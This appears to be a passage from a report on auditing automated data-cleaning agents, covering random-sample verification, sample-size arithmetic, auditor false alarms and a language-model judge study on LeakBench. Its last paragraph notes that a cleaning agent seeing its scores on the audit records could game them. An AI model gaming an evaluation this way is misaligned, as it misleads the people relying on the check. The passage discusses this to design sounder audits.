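All these checks need someone to supply labels, rules or correct values. The most direct way to get them is to pick records at random and verify each against a source outside the table, such as a paper form, a second measurement or the person concerned. Rereading the table is not enough, because an invented age of 40 looks as plausible as a real one.

Krishnan and Wu say human input is often too expensive for an entire large dataset, so some systems learn from a small sample cleaned by hand and apply the result to the rest. Liu and colleagues call manual labelling slow and inconsistent. Neither paper gives figures for what an audit costs or how often auditors are wrong.

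If auditors check 300 randomly chosen records and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. At ten minutes per record, the check takes 50 hours. But if an agent has damaged one record in 1,000, a sample of that size has only a 26 per cent chance of including a damaged record. Auditors should therefore take extra samples from the cells the agent changed and the rows it deleted, where damage is most likely.

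The auditors' mistakes matter most when few records are wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are wrong, and an auditor finds all 10 but also flags 2 per cent of the correct records. The auditor would report about 30 errors, three times the true number. Having a second person check every flagged record would remove many of the false alarms with little extra work.

Replacing the auditors with a language model would be cheaper, but there is little evidence that it works. Bao and colleagues had a language model judge 22 LeakBench submissions, and it agreed with their program on 74.5 per cent of the verdicts. Nobody has established that the program is right, so this figure doesn't show how accurate the model is. The team is now asking clinicians and statisticians to judge the same submissions, but has not published any results.

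The same 300 verified records can measure the errors left by all 112 of L2C-TFM's basic pipelines without further human work, because every candidate pipeline starts from the same dirty table. The records also let a user check how closely the quality score tracks real quality, which they need to know to set a distributional penalty or an early-stopping rule. But if the agent sees its results on those records after each attempt, it can game those results too, so the final judgement needs a fresh sample.
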